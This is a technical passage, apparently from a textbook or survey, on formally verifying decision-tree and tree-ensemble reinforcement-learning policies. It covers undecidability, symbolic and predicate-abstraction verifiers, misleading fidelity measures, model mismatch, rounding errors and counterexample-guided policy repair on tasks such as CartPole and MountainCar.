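These successes depend on the particular trees and tasks. Schilling and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide, for every tree, whether the policy eventually reaches its goal safely. This holds even if the environment only adds the action to the state, as in the one-variable example.

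The reason is that such a system can act as a computer. Its variables can be two counters and the number of the current program line. The tree tests which line comes next and whether a counter is zero, and the chosen leaf adds 1 to a counter, subtracts 1, or jumps to another line. Two counters are enough to run any program. If the goal is to reach the line that stops the program, a verifier that worked for every tree could determine whether any given program stops, which is impossible.

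With a step limit, the problem becomes solvable but is *PSPACE-complete*, meaning that it is as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory and unlimited time. Most computer scientists think PSPACE-complete problems are harder than 3-SAT. Trees are easier to verify in the cases that people have tried, but not in the worst case.

### When the states are whole numbers

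If every state variable is a whole number within fixed limits, a verifier can compute the reachable states exactly. *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) does this with *binary decision diagrams*, graphs that can represent a huge set of states without listing each one. The policies it verifies are *tree ensembles*, in which each tree gives every action a score and the policy takes the action with the highest total.

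The verifier repeatedly computes the successors of the states it has just reached. It stops when it reaches an unsafe state or finds no new states, which proves the policy safe for any number of steps. Computing in advance the states in which the policy chooses each action usually took much longer than the search, so Schubert and Höller also tried doing this only for newly reached states. With 12 hours and 4 gigabytes of memory per policy, this version determined whether 27 of 30 policies were safe. Other versions did so for two more. For the last policy, they could show only that no unsafe state can be reached within 28 steps.

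*Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Jain, Cascioli and colleagues, 2024) instead groups states by which conditions on a list they satisfy, and checks the groups with a solver built for tree ensembles.

For random environments, programs such as PRISM can calculate the probability of a violation from a finite table of transitions. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses PRISM to check 18 properties of trees extracted from teams of communicating agents. A whole team has too many joint states to check at once, so the method checks agents in pairs and adds up the pairs' failure probabilities. The sum is an upper bound on the probability that at least one pair fails.

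### High returns and short proofs

König and colleagues tested whether a high average return indicates that a tree is safe. They trained 21 CartPole trees with VIPER and 32 with SYMPOL, and selected three of each with an average return of at least 490 out of 500. They then used their verifier to try to prove that each selected tree keeps the pole and cart within their limits for 200 steps from every start state.

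| Tree | Proved for 10 steps | Proved for 200 steps | Failing episode found |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIPER, depth 3 | Yes | No | Yes |
| VIPER, depth 9 | Yes | No | None reported |
| VIPER, depth 10 | Yes | No | Yes, from 12 of 100 million starts |
| SYMPOL, depth 7 (three trees) | Yes | No | None reported |

For one of the six trees, the proof reached only 27 steps, or about half a second, despite the tree's near-maximal return.

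The depth-10 tree is the one whose failures a test of 1,000 episodes would almost certainly miss. The chance of seeing at least one is

$$1 - (1 - 1.2 \times 10^{-7})^{1000} \approx 0.00012$$

or about 0.012 percent. An evaluator would need 5.8 million episodes for an even chance of seeing one.

A larger group of SYMPOL trees shows the same mismatch. König and colleagues later tried to repair 24 policies, which were 12 trees, each in a full and a pruned version with the same behaviour. These policies had an average return of 496, but the proofs covered only 63.8 steps on average. That average is not typical of all the trees they trained, because they chose these ones for having a possible violation that the verifier reached before it ran out of memory.

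The paper concludes that average return can't be used to tell whether a policy is safe or to rank policies by safety. The six trees clearly support the first claim but are weak evidence for the second, because all six had nearly the same return. Testing the second claim would require trees with a wide range of returns.

A tree that has not been proved safe for 200 steps may still be safe. As with neural policies, the box that left the safe set may contain only states that never occur. The verifier may also have run out of memory, in which case the number of proved steps is just where it stopped. Only a concrete episode that breaks the limits shows that a tree fails.

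König and colleagues looked for such episodes by simulating the VIPER trees from 100 million random start states. They found failures within 200 steps for 20 of the 21 trees. Most of these failures are unsurprising, since only three of the 21 trees had an average return of 490 or more, and some had as few as two leaves. The tree with no failures appears to be the one of depth 9. If it passed all 100 million episodes, its failure probability is at most about 3 in 100 million, with 95 percent confidence, but it may still fail from some start states. For the three SYMPOL trees, König and colleagues report neither a proof for 200 steps nor a failing episode, so it is unknown whether these trees are safe over that horizon.

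## Comparing the tree with the neural policy it imitates

An extracted tree usually replaces a neural policy that already works, so the evaluator has to find out how much return the tree loses and what guarantees it adds. This requires the same measurements on both policies, from the same start states.

### What to measure

| Measure | Why it matters | An unfair version |
|---|---|---|
| Average return, with an interval for the difference | Shows what the tree costs in ordinary use | The policies face different start states |
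| Worst return | Reveals a bad failure that the average hides | One policy runs more episodes |
| Fidelity | Shows how often the tree departs from the oracle | Only the oracle's own states count |
| Size | Affects reading and verification | Tree nodes against network weights |
| Properties proved | Covers start states that nobody sampled | A proof for one policy against an average for the other |
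| Time to prove | Shows whether a new proof after retraining is affordable | Different tools, time limits or precision |

Both policies should also choose actions in the same way. If the neural policy samples its actions during the test, the tree can score higher simply because it never takes an unlikely one.

When comparing the two policies' worst returns, the evaluator should search equally hard for failures of both. If a search finds ten starts from which the tree fails, and the evaluator then runs the network from those ten, the network will look safer because nobody has searched for its own failures. The test still helps trace a failure to its cause, because if the network succeeds from a start where the tree fails, the extraction introduced that failure. König and colleagues report no such test of the neural policies behind their failing VIPER trees, so the trees may have inherited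 some of the failures.

A proof about the tree can't be compared directly with the network's average reward over rollouts, so the two results don't show which policy is safer. A fair comparison uses the same property, start set, horizon and environment model for both policies. It also states whether the network has a known counterexample, its verification ran out of time, or nobody tried to verify it.

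Verification times should be reported with the result of the attempt. König and colleagues report a median of 180 seconds per CartPole verification on a data-centre graphics processor, but none of their fine-tuning runs ended with a proof for all 200 steps, so 180 seconds is not the time it takes to prove a tree safe.

According to *Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), there was no established benchmark at the time for comparing different kinds of model on both accuracy and formal verification. Closed-loop verification still has no standard benchmark.

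### VIPER's trees and their neural policies

The best-known comparison dates from 2018. Bastani and colleagues reported these returns for VIPER's trees and the policies they imitated:

| Task | Neural policy | Tree | Nodes in the tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 769 |
| CartPole, moving right | 200.0 | 200.0 | 3 |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 4,189 | 4,014 | 9,757 |

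Both policies get the highest possible scores on Pong and CartPole, so these scores can't show which policy is better. The CartPole oracle was scored over 100 episodes, so its failure probability could still be as high as 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. On half-cheetah, the tree scored 175 points lower than the neural policy, or about 4 percent, despite its size. Bastani and colleagues give no confidence interval for either score, so it is unclear how much of the difference is due to chance.

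They also compared how long it takes to check robustness, which is the distance from a given state to the nearest state where the policy chooses a different action. With the tree, each of the five Pong states took just under 2.9 seconds. For a neural network, they used Reluplex, a leading verifier at the time. Four of the states took 12, 136, 641 and 649 seconds, and the check on the fifth had produced no answer after an hour.

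Bastani and colleagues trained the network in this test separately, on the tree's inputs, because the policy that the tree had imitated worked from screen images. The times therefore compare two unrelated Pong players. The tree's shorter time is more impressive because the calculation on the tree located the distance to within 0.00001, while the search on the network located it to within 0.1. But neural verifiers have improved greatly since 2018, so the ratio between the times is now only of historical interest.

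### Why fidelity misleads

Fidelity is easy to measure and easy to overrate. Suppose a tree picks the oracle's action on 99.9 percent of steps and its errors are independent. The share of 200-step episodes with at least one error is

$$1 - 0.999^{200} \approx 0.18$$

or 18 percent. If every error comes while the pole is almost upright, the tree may lose nothing. If every error comes when the pole is about to fall, 18 percent of the episodes fail.

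Errors are rarely independent, because a tree repeats a mistake whenever the state returns to the same region. In 200-step episodes, an error rate of 0.1 percent means 0.2 errors per episode on average. The same fidelity could mean one error in 20 percent of episodes or 200 errors in 0.1 percent of them.

Fidelity also depends on which policy's states the evaluator counts. A tree's mistakes can lead it to states that the oracle rarely visits, so the evaluator should measure fidelity on the tree's own episodes as well as the oracle's.

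Even then, a disagreement may be harmless, as when two actions are equally good, or an improvement, if the oracle was wrong. A policy can also agree with the oracle in 99 of 100 decisions and earn no reward, as in the example with the row of states.

A better measure is the value that each decision loses. Let V*ₜ and Q*ₜ be the oracle's value and Q-function from step t onwards. Bastani and colleagues prove that the gap in expected return between the oracle π* and the tree π̂ is exactly

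$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \bigl(V^*_t(s_t) - Q^*_t(s_t, \hat\pi(s_t))\bigr)\right]$$

where the states come from the tree's own episodes. In a deterministic environment, the proof takes two lines. The value of an action is its reward plus the value of the next state, so each term equals V*ₜ(sₜ) − rₜ − V*ₜ₊₁(sₜ₊₁). Adding up the terms cancels all the values except the first, which leaves the oracle's return minus the tree's.

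With 0.2 errors per episode, each losing one point, the tree's average return is 0.2 points below the oracle's. An evaluator can list the decisions that lose the most to see where the tree goes wrong. But the oracle's learned Q-function is only an estimate, so the evaluator should still run both policies to measure the gap.

### A bound on the return gap

VIPER's error bound does not mention the size of the tree, although size limits how well a tree can imitate. Chen, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *RGMDT*, prove a bound that does. With J̄ for the average reward per step, it is

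$$\bar J(\pi^*) - \bar J(\hat\pi) \;\le\; O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{\log_2(L+1) - 1}}\; Q_{\max}\right)$$

L is the limit on the tree's size, and the expression under ε is the depth of a perfectly balanced tree with L nodes. ε is the average *cosine distance* between a state's vector of action values and the average vector of the leaf that the state falls into. The cosine distance between two vectors is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between them. Q_max is the length of the longest action-value vector.

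The idea is that states can share a leaf at little cost if their actions have similar relative values. Here are three invented pairs of CartPole states, with the values of pushing left and right:

| State A | State B | Cosine distance | Loss from sharing one action |
|---|---|---|---|
| (400, 399) | (399, 400) | 0.000003 | 1 point in one state |
| (4, 400) | (400, 4) | 0.98 | 396 points in one state |
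| (4, 400) | (399, 400) | 0.28 | None |

Fidelity is the same for the first two pairs, because in each pair an action shared by both states must be wrong in one of them. The cosine distance differs between these two pairs, but it is also well above zero for the last pair, where both states have the same best action, so the bound can be far too pessimistic.

The bound is also hard to turn into a useful number. The O notation omits a constant, and the depth formula assumes a balanced tree. CartPole gives one point per step, so the average reward can't fall by more than 1. With a discount factor of 0.99, an action can be worth up to about 100, which makes Q_max about 141. Even if the omitted constant were 1, a tree of depth one would need an ε below 0.00005 for the bound to be less than 1. Like VIPER's bound, this bound limits only the average loss.

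Chen and colleagues use the bound mainly to guide how they build trees. Their method groups states with similar action values and then separates the groups with slanted cuts, which are a problem for verifiers that work with boxes.

The results on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, are mixed. With 80,000 training samples and 64 nodes, the method's trees had an average reward of 777, and the best of three alternatives averaged 453. With ten times as many samples, the method's average fell to 459, while a random forest averaged 490. The alternatives copied recorded actions, which is known to work badly, so the Hopper results don't show whether the method beats VIPER.

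### How predicate abstraction works

Jain and colleagues made a much closer comparison by verifying the neural policies that the trees had imitated. They used *predicate abstraction*, which Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann (2022) had applied to neural policies in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*. This method uses a list of yes-or-no questions about states, called *predicates*, and groups states with the same answers into one *abstract state*.

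Suppose a robot is d steps from a wall, where d is a whole number. It starts with d at least 5 and crashes if d reaches 0. The policy moves forward if d is 3 or more and waits if d is 2. If d is 1, it moves forward, which is a mistake. The verifier starts with two predicates, "d is at least 5" and "d is 0", which give three abstract states:

- Far: d is 5 or more.
- Near: d is from 1 to 4.
- Crashed: d is 0.

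The verifier draws an arrow from one abstract state to another if the policy moves the robot from at least one real state in the first to a real state in the second. It draws an arrow from Far to Near because the robot moves from 5 to 4, and another from Near to Crashed because the robot would move from 1 to 0. These arrows form a path from the start to a crash.

No real episode follows this path, because the robot stops at 2 and never reaches 1. When the verifier finds that a path is *spurious* in this way, it adds a predicate, here "d is at least 2". This splits Near into one group with d from 2 to 4 and another with d equal to 1. No arrow leads from the first group to the second, so the policy is safe. If the path had matched a real episode, the verifier would have reported a failure.

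The proof needs only four abstract states, whether the robot starts 5 steps from the wall or 5,000, and it has no step limit. The hard part is deciding whether each arrow exists, because the verifier must check whether the policy picks a given action in any of a group of states. For a neural policy, Vinzent and colleagues use a solver built for neural networks to do this. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann, 2026) extends the method to probabilistic verification.

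Jain and colleagues replaced the neural solver with Veritas, which is built for tree ensembles. Veritas accepts only box constraints, such as "x is between 2 and 5", but predicate abstraction also requires relations between variables, such as "y is x plus 3". They added trees to the ensemble to enforce these relations. For each combination of whole numbers that breaks the relation, an extra tree lowers the score of the action being checked so much that the action can't be chosen, so Veritas finds only states that satisfy the relation. For variables that aren't whole numbers, the extra trees apply the penalty to entire boxes in which the relation can't hold.

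### Tree ensembles against their neural teachers

Three of the four test problems use whole numbers: stacking blocks, delivering packages by truck, and Beluga, which is based on a storage problem at Airbus. In Beluga, aircraft parts may not arrive in the order the factory needs them, and the policy must never fill every storage rack. In the fourth problem, a small robot called Turtlebot has to avoid obstacles.

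For the whole-number problems, Jain and colleagues ran each neural policy from 5,000 random start states and trained two kinds of tree ensemble, random forests and gradient-boosted trees, to predict its action values. The ensembles had 5 to 30 trees and depth limits of 4 to 15. The researchers then ran every ensemble from 10,000 other start states, discarded those that behaved unsafely, and kept the one of each kind with the highest reward. They also discarded neural policies that had failed in testing or scored more than 1 percent below the best one, so both the neural policies and the ensembles had passed a simulation test before verification.

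On the whole-number problems, the ensembles nearly always matched their teachers. Their fidelity was close to 1, and they earned about the same rewards and reached the goal in about the same share of episodes. The exception was Beluga, where good ensembles were sometimes hard to train.

Verification was faster for the ensembles than for their teachers in every case but one, often by orders of magnitude. In several cases, the verifier proved an ensemble safe, sometimes within seconds, but reached the 12-hour time limit on its teacher. As far as Jain and colleagues could verify, the best ensemble was safe whenever its teacher was.

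Schubert and Höller later reran predicate abstraction on 30 of these ensembles. It settled 26 within the time and memory limits, 21 of them in less than half a minute each. The slowest of the 26 took almost three and a half hours. Ensembles can therefore still be hard to verify, though they are usually easier than networks.

For Turtlebot, Jain and colleagues asked whether the robot ever hits an obstacle initially K steps away. For a safe neural policy, verification took about the same time for every K, as it would for the robot and the wall.

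This is the best evidence that replacing a network with trees makes verification easier with little loss of return, at least on planning problems of this size. However, the results are for ensembles, so they don't show that one small tree would have matched the networks. An ensemble of 30 trees also has no single path that explains an action, because the action depends on the sum of 30 scores.

### A proof for the tree does not cover the network

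A single decision can break a guarantee that covers every start state, so even with a fidelity of 99.99 percent, a proof for the tree may not hold for the network.

One of the neural policies for Turtlebot could drive the robot into a wall. Jain and colleagues trained tree ensembles to imitate it and proved that the ensembles were safe. The ensembles turned on the last step before the wall instead of driving on. Nothing in their training rewarded this, and Jain and colleagues call it a coincidence. Anyone who took the proof as evidence that the neural policy was safe would have deployed a robot that could hit a wall. In toy Pong, by contrast, the tree had a counterexample that did not affect the neural policy it imitated.

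A proof about the tree would also hold for the network if the network chose the same action as the tree in every state the tree can reach from the start set, because the two policies would then produce identical episodes. An evaluator could try to prove this by using a neural verifier to check, for each box in the tree's proof, whether the network ever picks a different action there. These one-step checks are easier than a closed-loop proof for the network, but they will usually fail near the tree's thresholds because the network's decision boundaries rarely coincide with them.

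The deployed policy should be the one the proof covers. If the half-cheetah tree had a proof and the network did not, the owner would have to deploy the tree and give up the 175 points of return to get the guarantee. Deploying the network on the basis of the tree's proof would give the higher return without the guarantee.

### Verification time and readability

People also want trees because they can read them, and some researchers have used verification time as a stand-in for readability. Kohler, Delfosse and colleagues (2025) object in *Evaluating Interpretable Reinforcement Learning by Distilling Policies into Programs* that such comparisons don't separate the effect of the policy from that of the verification tool. Bastani and colleagues checked the tree with one program and the network with a very different one, so part of the difference in time may come from the programs.

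Later results show how large this effect can be. Schubert and Höller's method took 12 seconds to verify a random forest policy for stacking six blocks, while predicate abstraction took 2,118 seconds to verify the same policy. Jain and colleagues found that general-purpose solvers took at least ten times as long as Veritas on all but the smallest problems.

Trees were easier to verify than neural policies even with the same tool. Jain and colleagues also ran nuXmv, a general model checker, on both kinds of policy. It handled many of the tree ensembles, in some domains about as well as predicate abstraction did. With the neural policies, its only success was finding unsafe paths in the truck problem.

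But easy verification does not make a policy easy to read. Predicate abstraction reached a result on one Beluga ensemble in 15 seconds, although the ensemble had 30 trees with a depth limit of six. Bastani and colleagues presented their own verification times as evidence about verification and distinguished their goal from that of earlier work on interpretability. The objection therefore applies less to their experiment than to the conclusion that a policy is readable because a program can check it quickly.

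Kohler and colleagues propose measuring *simulatability*, how easily a person could work out the policy's action by hand. They estimate it without human readers, using the time a computer takes to choose one action and the policy's size in bytes. A tree can do well on one measure and poorly on the other. For example, a balanced tree with 64 leaves contains 63 tests but uses only six for each decision. A person would therefore read six tests to check one decision, but all 63 to understand the whole policy.

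Every policy is rewritten as a plain Python program that does one operation at a time, so that the measurements are comparable. A linear policy for MountainCar, for example, becomes three weighted sums and two comparisons. Without this step, policies of the same type scored almost the same regardless of their size, because software libraries hide most of the work.

Researchers trained about 40,000 small policies, including linear formulas, trees and small networks, to imitate neural experts. On simple control tasks, trees chose actions faster than networks, but a network could take up fewer bytes than a tree with a similar number of parameters. The best balance of return and simplicity came from a small network on LunarLander and from a tree on Pong. On the Atari game Seaquest, where the state has 180 numbers, none of the small policies reached the required score.

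Kohler and colleagues also timed the verification of their networks, using 500 random queries per environment. Networks that were simpler by the paper's two measures were much faster to verify. The researchers left out the trees because trees would have needed a different verifier, so their data can't show whether trees are faster to verify than networks of similar simplicity.

Neither measure involves a person. Kohler and colleagues support them by noting that they agree with earlier user studies, in which people found decision trees easier to understand than models built from equations. Those studies concerned classifiers, such as models that predict what a protein does. A classifier gives one answer per case, while a CartPole policy makes hundreds of decisions that affect each other. A reader may follow every test in a tree and still be unable to tell whether the pole will stay up. Kohler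 and colleagues acknowledge part of this problem when they note that an operator might have to reread a policy at every step of an episode.

An evaluator who wants to claim that people can follow a particular tree should test it with its intended users. The evaluator could ask them to predict the tree's action in new states or to find a deliberately inserted mistake.

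## Reading the verdict and repairing a policy that fails

A "safe" verdict holds only for the start states, number of steps and equations that were checked. An evaluator who wants to rely on it should be able to specify five things, which the table lists for the MountainCar trees that König and colleagues repaired and then proved safe.

| Item | Question | MountainCar proof |
|---|---|---|
| Start set | Where may an episode begin? | Any position from −0.6 to −0.4, at rest |
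| Horizon | How many steps does the proof cover? | 200 |
| Property | What exactly did the verifier prove? | The car reaches position 0.45 |
| Environment model | Which equations, and how much error do they allow for? | The simulator's equations, with no disturbance |
| Arithmetic | Does the proof allow for rounding? | Yes, every bound is rounded outwards |

### Start set, horizon and property

One of the docking policies that Kresse and colleagues trained broke the speed limit in 4.4 percent of 1,000 simulated episodes, which began on a circle 130 metres from the target spacecraft. The verifier still proved the policy safe without any repair. Both results are correct because the proof covers only episodes that start in a region on one side of the target, and most of the circle lies outside that region.

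The yearly competition for neural controllers sets the same docking task with a horizon of 40 one-second steps. Kresse and colleagues had to compute more than 850 steps before every set of states reached the dock. The speed limit is about 0.4 metres per second 100 metres from the dock and falls to 0.2 at the dock. A spacecraft that starts 100 metres away and obeys the limit travels at most 16 metres in 40 steps, so a 40-step proof does not cover the part of the approach where the limit is strictest.

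The competition's property is also incomplete. It consists only of the speed limit, so a spacecraft that never docks can satisfy it. Kresse and colleagues instead proved that their policies obey the limit until the spacecraft docks. The CartPole property "the pole stays up" has a similar gap, because a policy can satisfy it while swinging the pole back and forth forever, like the unstable tree of Bastani and colleagues.

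A good way to find such omissions is to look for a useless policy that would pass. In Kresse and colleagues' cruise-control task, the property is that the car never hits the one in front. A policy that always brakes as hard as possible satisfies it from every starting state where a collision can be avoided, but earns no reward for driving.

### When the model is wrong

Bastani and colleagues used linearised equations in their ten-step CartPole proof without bounding the linearisation error. The error is probably harmless over so few steps, but the proof does not establish that.

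A larger mismatch undermined a proof about a real car. In *Case Study*, Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) trained neural policies to steer a small racing car around a corner in a hallway. The policies received 21 distance readings from a laser scanner, and the environment model calculated each reading from the car's position and the walls. For seven of the twelve policies, a verifier proved that the car would stay at least 0.3 metres from the walls for seven seconds.

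The researchers then drove the real car ten times with each policy, first with most of the reflective surfaces in the hallway covered and then with the hallway as it was. The table gives the total number of runs in which the car did not hit a wall.

| Policies | Reflective surfaces covered | Hallway unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Seven with a proof | 64 of 70 | 47 of 70 |
| Five without a proof | 45 of 50 | 29 of 50 |

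Two of the policies with a proof were each safe in nine of ten runs with the reflective surfaces covered. In the unchanged hallway, one was safe in none of its ten runs and the other in two. When a surface reflected a laser beam away, the scanner detected nothing there, which the model did not allow for. With the surfaces covered, the policies without a proof did just as well as those with one, so the figures don't support Ivanov and colleagues' conclusion that verification correlated strongly with safe driving in that setting. The runs in the covered hallway show that the model was roughly right, but they don't show that policies with a proof are better.

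### Allowing for disturbances

An evaluator can make a proof cover more than one exact model by adding an unknown error to every step:

$$s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t) + w_t, \qquad |w_t| \le \bar w$$

The verifier must then prove the property for every possible sequence of errors. If it succeeds, the proof holds for any real system whose next state is always within w̄ of the model's prediction. For a linearised model, w̄ must be at least the largest difference between the linear and true equations in the region the proof covers.

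The one-variable tree that adds 0.3 when s ≤ 0.5 and otherwise subtracts 0.4 shows how this works. Without disturbances, the start set [0.4, 0.6] leads to [0.3, 0.5] after two steps. With w̄ = 0.05, it leads to [0.2, 0.6], which is twice as wide and straddles the threshold again. The tree still keeps s between 0 and 1 for ever, and it does so for any w̄ up to 0.1. To see this, take the interval (0, 0.9] and w̄ = 0.1:

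$$(0, 0.5] + 0.3 \pm 0.1 = (0.2, 0.9], \qquad (0.5, 0.9] - 0.4 \pm 0.1 = (0, 0.6]$$

Both results lie inside (0, 0.9], so the state can't leave that interval. With w̄ = 0.12 the policy really can fail, because a state of 0.51 could move to 0.51 − 0.4 − 0.12 = −0.01.

Disturbances increase computing time because they widen the sets, which then straddle more thresholds, and the verifier has to split them more often. Closed-loop proofs can be slow even without disturbances. For one of the racing policies, Ivanov and colleagues had to cut a start range of 20 centimetres into pieces 2 millimetres wide. Verifying seven seconds of driving took about 115 hours of processor time in total, or more than an hour per piece on average. Only about a tenth of the verification time went on the neural network, and the rest went on the model of the car and its scanner.

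Allowing for more uncertainty in the model can shrink the set of provably safe states. A car at 20 m/s that brakes at exactly 5 m/s² needs 40 metres to stop. If the model allows the brakes to deliver as little as 4 m/s², the car may need 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres. The guarantee then no longer covers states in which the car is travelling at 20 m/s and the obstacle is between 40 and 50 metres away. The policy has to brake earlier, which may lower its return.

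The error bound also has to hold in practice. A small bound on each laser reading would not have helped the racing car, because a reflected beam can throw a reading off by almost five metres, the scanner's full range. Modelling the fault directly would be better. Ivanov and colleagues did this in simulation by removing five readings near the corner, and four of their policies then drove safely in 24 to 83 percent of runs. They could not train a policy that coped with the missing readings. Marzari and colleagues list disturbances and model mismatch among the field's open problems.

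### Rounding errors

Computers store numbers with limited precision, and a verifier that ignores this can be wrong in either direction. The verifier *ReluVal* avoids the problem by rounding outwards. Its developers' paper, *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals* (2018), gives an example. Suppose a neuron's output lies between 0.00000001 and 0.00000002, and the computer keeps seven decimal places. Ordinary rounding turns the range into [0, 0]. If the next layer multiplies by 1,000, the computed range stays at [0, 0], while the true range is [0.00001, 0.00002]. Outward rounding gives [0, 0.0000001] before the multiplication and [0, 0.0001] after it, which is wider than the true range but contains it.

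The same paper reports that rounding led the verifier Reluplex to give false counterexamples for two of the aircraft collision-avoidance networks. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found cases of the opposite and more dangerous mistake, in which a verifier wrongly certified image classifiers as robust.

Even a verifier that rounds outwards may prove a property that the deployed network doesn't have. Most verifiers bound what the network would compute with exact numbers, but the deployed network rounds at every operation, so its output can depend on the precision and the order of the operations. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ is 1 in double precision but 0 in single precision, which can't represent 2²⁴ + 1. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that correct bounds on the exact network need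 not hold for the deployed one. Every verifier they tested failed on networks designed to expose the difference. An ordinary policy is less likely to behave so differently, but the proof alone doesn't rule it out.

In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026), one verifier lost most of its certificates on three of five models when the researchers accounted for the network's rounding errors. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a mode that accounts for rounding in the verifier itself. This mode runs only on ordinary processors, not graphics processors, and users can turn it off for a faster analysis. An evaluator should therefore ask which settings were used as well as which tool.

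This problem affects decision trees less. A tree with a fixed action in each leaf only compares stored numbers, so it has no long sums whose order could change the action. Rounding still affects the verifier's boxes. The full and pruned CartPole trees of König and colleagues choose the same actions, but the proofs covered an average of 64.1 steps for the full trees and 63.5 for the pruned ones. They differ because rounding near the thresholds depends on how the tree is laid out. Both figures are valid, since outward rounding can only reduce the number of steps a proof covers.

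### Is the alarm real?

Verifiers over-approximate, so a policy with an "unsafe" or "unknown" verdict may still be safe. The evaluator should therefore look for a concrete episode that fails.

The episode has to begin in the start set, because a box that the verifier flags at a later step may contain states that the policy never reaches, and a failure from one of those would not break the guarantee. If the verifier flags a box at step 60, the evaluator should trace it back to the part of the start set it came from and sample starts there.

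König and colleagues used simulation to check a verifier's alarms on six MountainCar policies. They divided the start positions into 1,024 strips per policy, and the verifier could not prove that the car reaches the goal in time from 2,737 of the 6,144 strips. They then ran 1,024 episodes from each strip. In 2,698 of the unproved strips, or 98.6 percent, at least one car missed the deadline, so on this task an evaluator can treat an unproved strip as very likely to contain a real failure. The other 39 strips may be false alarms or may contain failures that the samples missed.

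In CartPole, the median error in a single step was at most 0.02 percent of a box's width. But a box that reaches even slightly across a threshold produces an extra piece with a different action, and that piece can end up far from any real episode. König and colleagues took the part of the start set that had led to the first violation, split it into 16 smaller boxes and verified each one. In 16 of 21 cases, every small box stayed safe beyond the step at which the verifier had reported the violation, so the first alarm was false, although the policy could still fail later. König and colleagues present their counterexamples as concrete failures, which is well supported for MountainCar but not for CartPole.

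So when replay finds no failure, the natural next step is to split the start set. Kresse and colleagues automate a different check. Their verifier saves time by merging all boxes that fall into the same region into one larger box, which can add states that never occur. When a merged box causes an alarm, the verifier repeats that part of the calculation without merging. If the alarm disappears, the verifier stops merging at that place and time and continues.

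### Retraining on counterexamples

If the failure is real, the owner can train a new policy and hope that it passes, or repair the old one. VESPA, the repair method of König and colleagues, uses the verifier's counterexamples to decide where training episodes begin. Each round has four steps:

1. The verifier follows boxes from the start set until one violates the property or the horizon ends.
2. The program traces each violating box back through the actions that led to it.
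3. Training continues for 100,000 steps. Half of the episodes begin in the traced-back regions and half in the ordinary start set, so that the policy does not forget what it already does well.
4. The verifier checks the new policy, which replaces the old one only if its proof is at least as long (CartPole) or if it covers more start positions (MountainCar).

The second step matters because a policy can't learn to prevent a fall that is already inevitable. On CartPole, the program goes back ten steps. On MountainCar, it goes back all 200 steps to the start, because the mistake that made the car miss the deadline may have happened at the beginning.

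König and colleagues measured the value of the counterexamples by running the same loop with every training episode beginning in the ordinary start set. The table gives averages over 48 runs per method on CartPole and 60 on MountainCar.

| Measure | Before repair | VESPA | Ordinary starts only |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole: steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| CartPole: proofs for all 200 steps | 0 | 0 | 0 |
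| CartPole: average return | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| MountainCar: start positions proved | 55.7% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| MountainCar: proofs for every start | 0 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| MountainCar: average return | 84 | 92 | 92 |

Much of the improvement comes from further training combined with a verifier that rejects bad candidates, since the loop without counterexamples also made large gains. The counterexamples mainly made the repair faster. On CartPole, VESPA's proofs covered 85 steps after two rounds, while the loop without counterexamples needed ten rounds to reach 85. After three rounds, VESPA was ahead in 26 of 48 paired runs and behind in 5. The verifier ran out of memory in 40 of the 48 VESPA runs, so the proofs might have gone further, which makes the final difference hard to judge.

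The evidence from MountainCar is weaker. VESPA finished with more proved start positions than the other loop in 13 of 60 pairs and with fewer in 5. If the methods were equally good and the pairs independent, a split at least that uneven would occur about 10 percent of the time. But the pairs are not fully independent, because the 60 runs began from only six distinct policies.

### Why repair cost return on one task

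On MountainCar, repairing the policy also tends to raise its reward, because a car that misses the 200-step deadline usually earns less than one that reaches the top quickly. The traced-back regions lie in the ordinary start set, so half of the training used start positions where the policy was doing badly and could improve its return.

On CartPole, König and colleagues suspect a mismatch in episode length. Their training episodes end at step 200, the horizon of the proof, but they measure the return over up to 500 steps. A policy that lets the cart drift slowly and reach the edge at step 300 therefore loses no reward in training.

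This can't be the whole explanation, because the loop without counterexamples also stopped at step 200 and lost only 19 points, while VESPA lost 73. But VESPA's training is even more concentrated on short episodes, since an episode that begins ten steps before a violation at step 65 has only about 145 steps left. Training so often on near-failures may also change thresholds that the tree needs in ordinary states. Nobody has yet separated these causes. Doing so would require repeating the repair with 500-step episodes.

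The average also exaggerates the loss in a typical run. VESPA's final policies had a median return of 492, but a minority of badly damaged policies pulled the mean down to 423. The loop could keep these policies because its rule for accepting a new policy ignored return on CartPole. An owner could add a minimum return to that rule, but this might reject some policies with longer proofs.

### Changing the action in chosen cells

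Retraining can change a policy's behaviour anywhere, including in states where it was already safe. ReachECO, the repair method of Kresse and colleagues, changes the action only in chosen parts of the state space. It works on policies that take one fixed action in each box, or *cell*, of that space, as their docking policies do. Bastani and colleagues made a similar repair by hand by adding a test to their decision tree for toy Pong.

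When the verifier finds a box B₀ from which the next step may be unsafe, ReachECO looks for another action there. If none works, the mistake came earlier, so the program goes back one step and looks for an action that leaves a safe choice afterwards. For two steps, the condition is

$$\exists a_0 \;\; \forall B_1 \in \text{Succ}(B_0, a_0) \;\; \exists a_1 : \; a_0 \text{ is safe from } B_0 \text{ and } a_1 \text{ is safe from } B_1$$

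where Succ(B₀, a₀) is the list of boxes that action a₀ can lead to. The program keeps going back until it finds a safe continuation or arrives at the start set.

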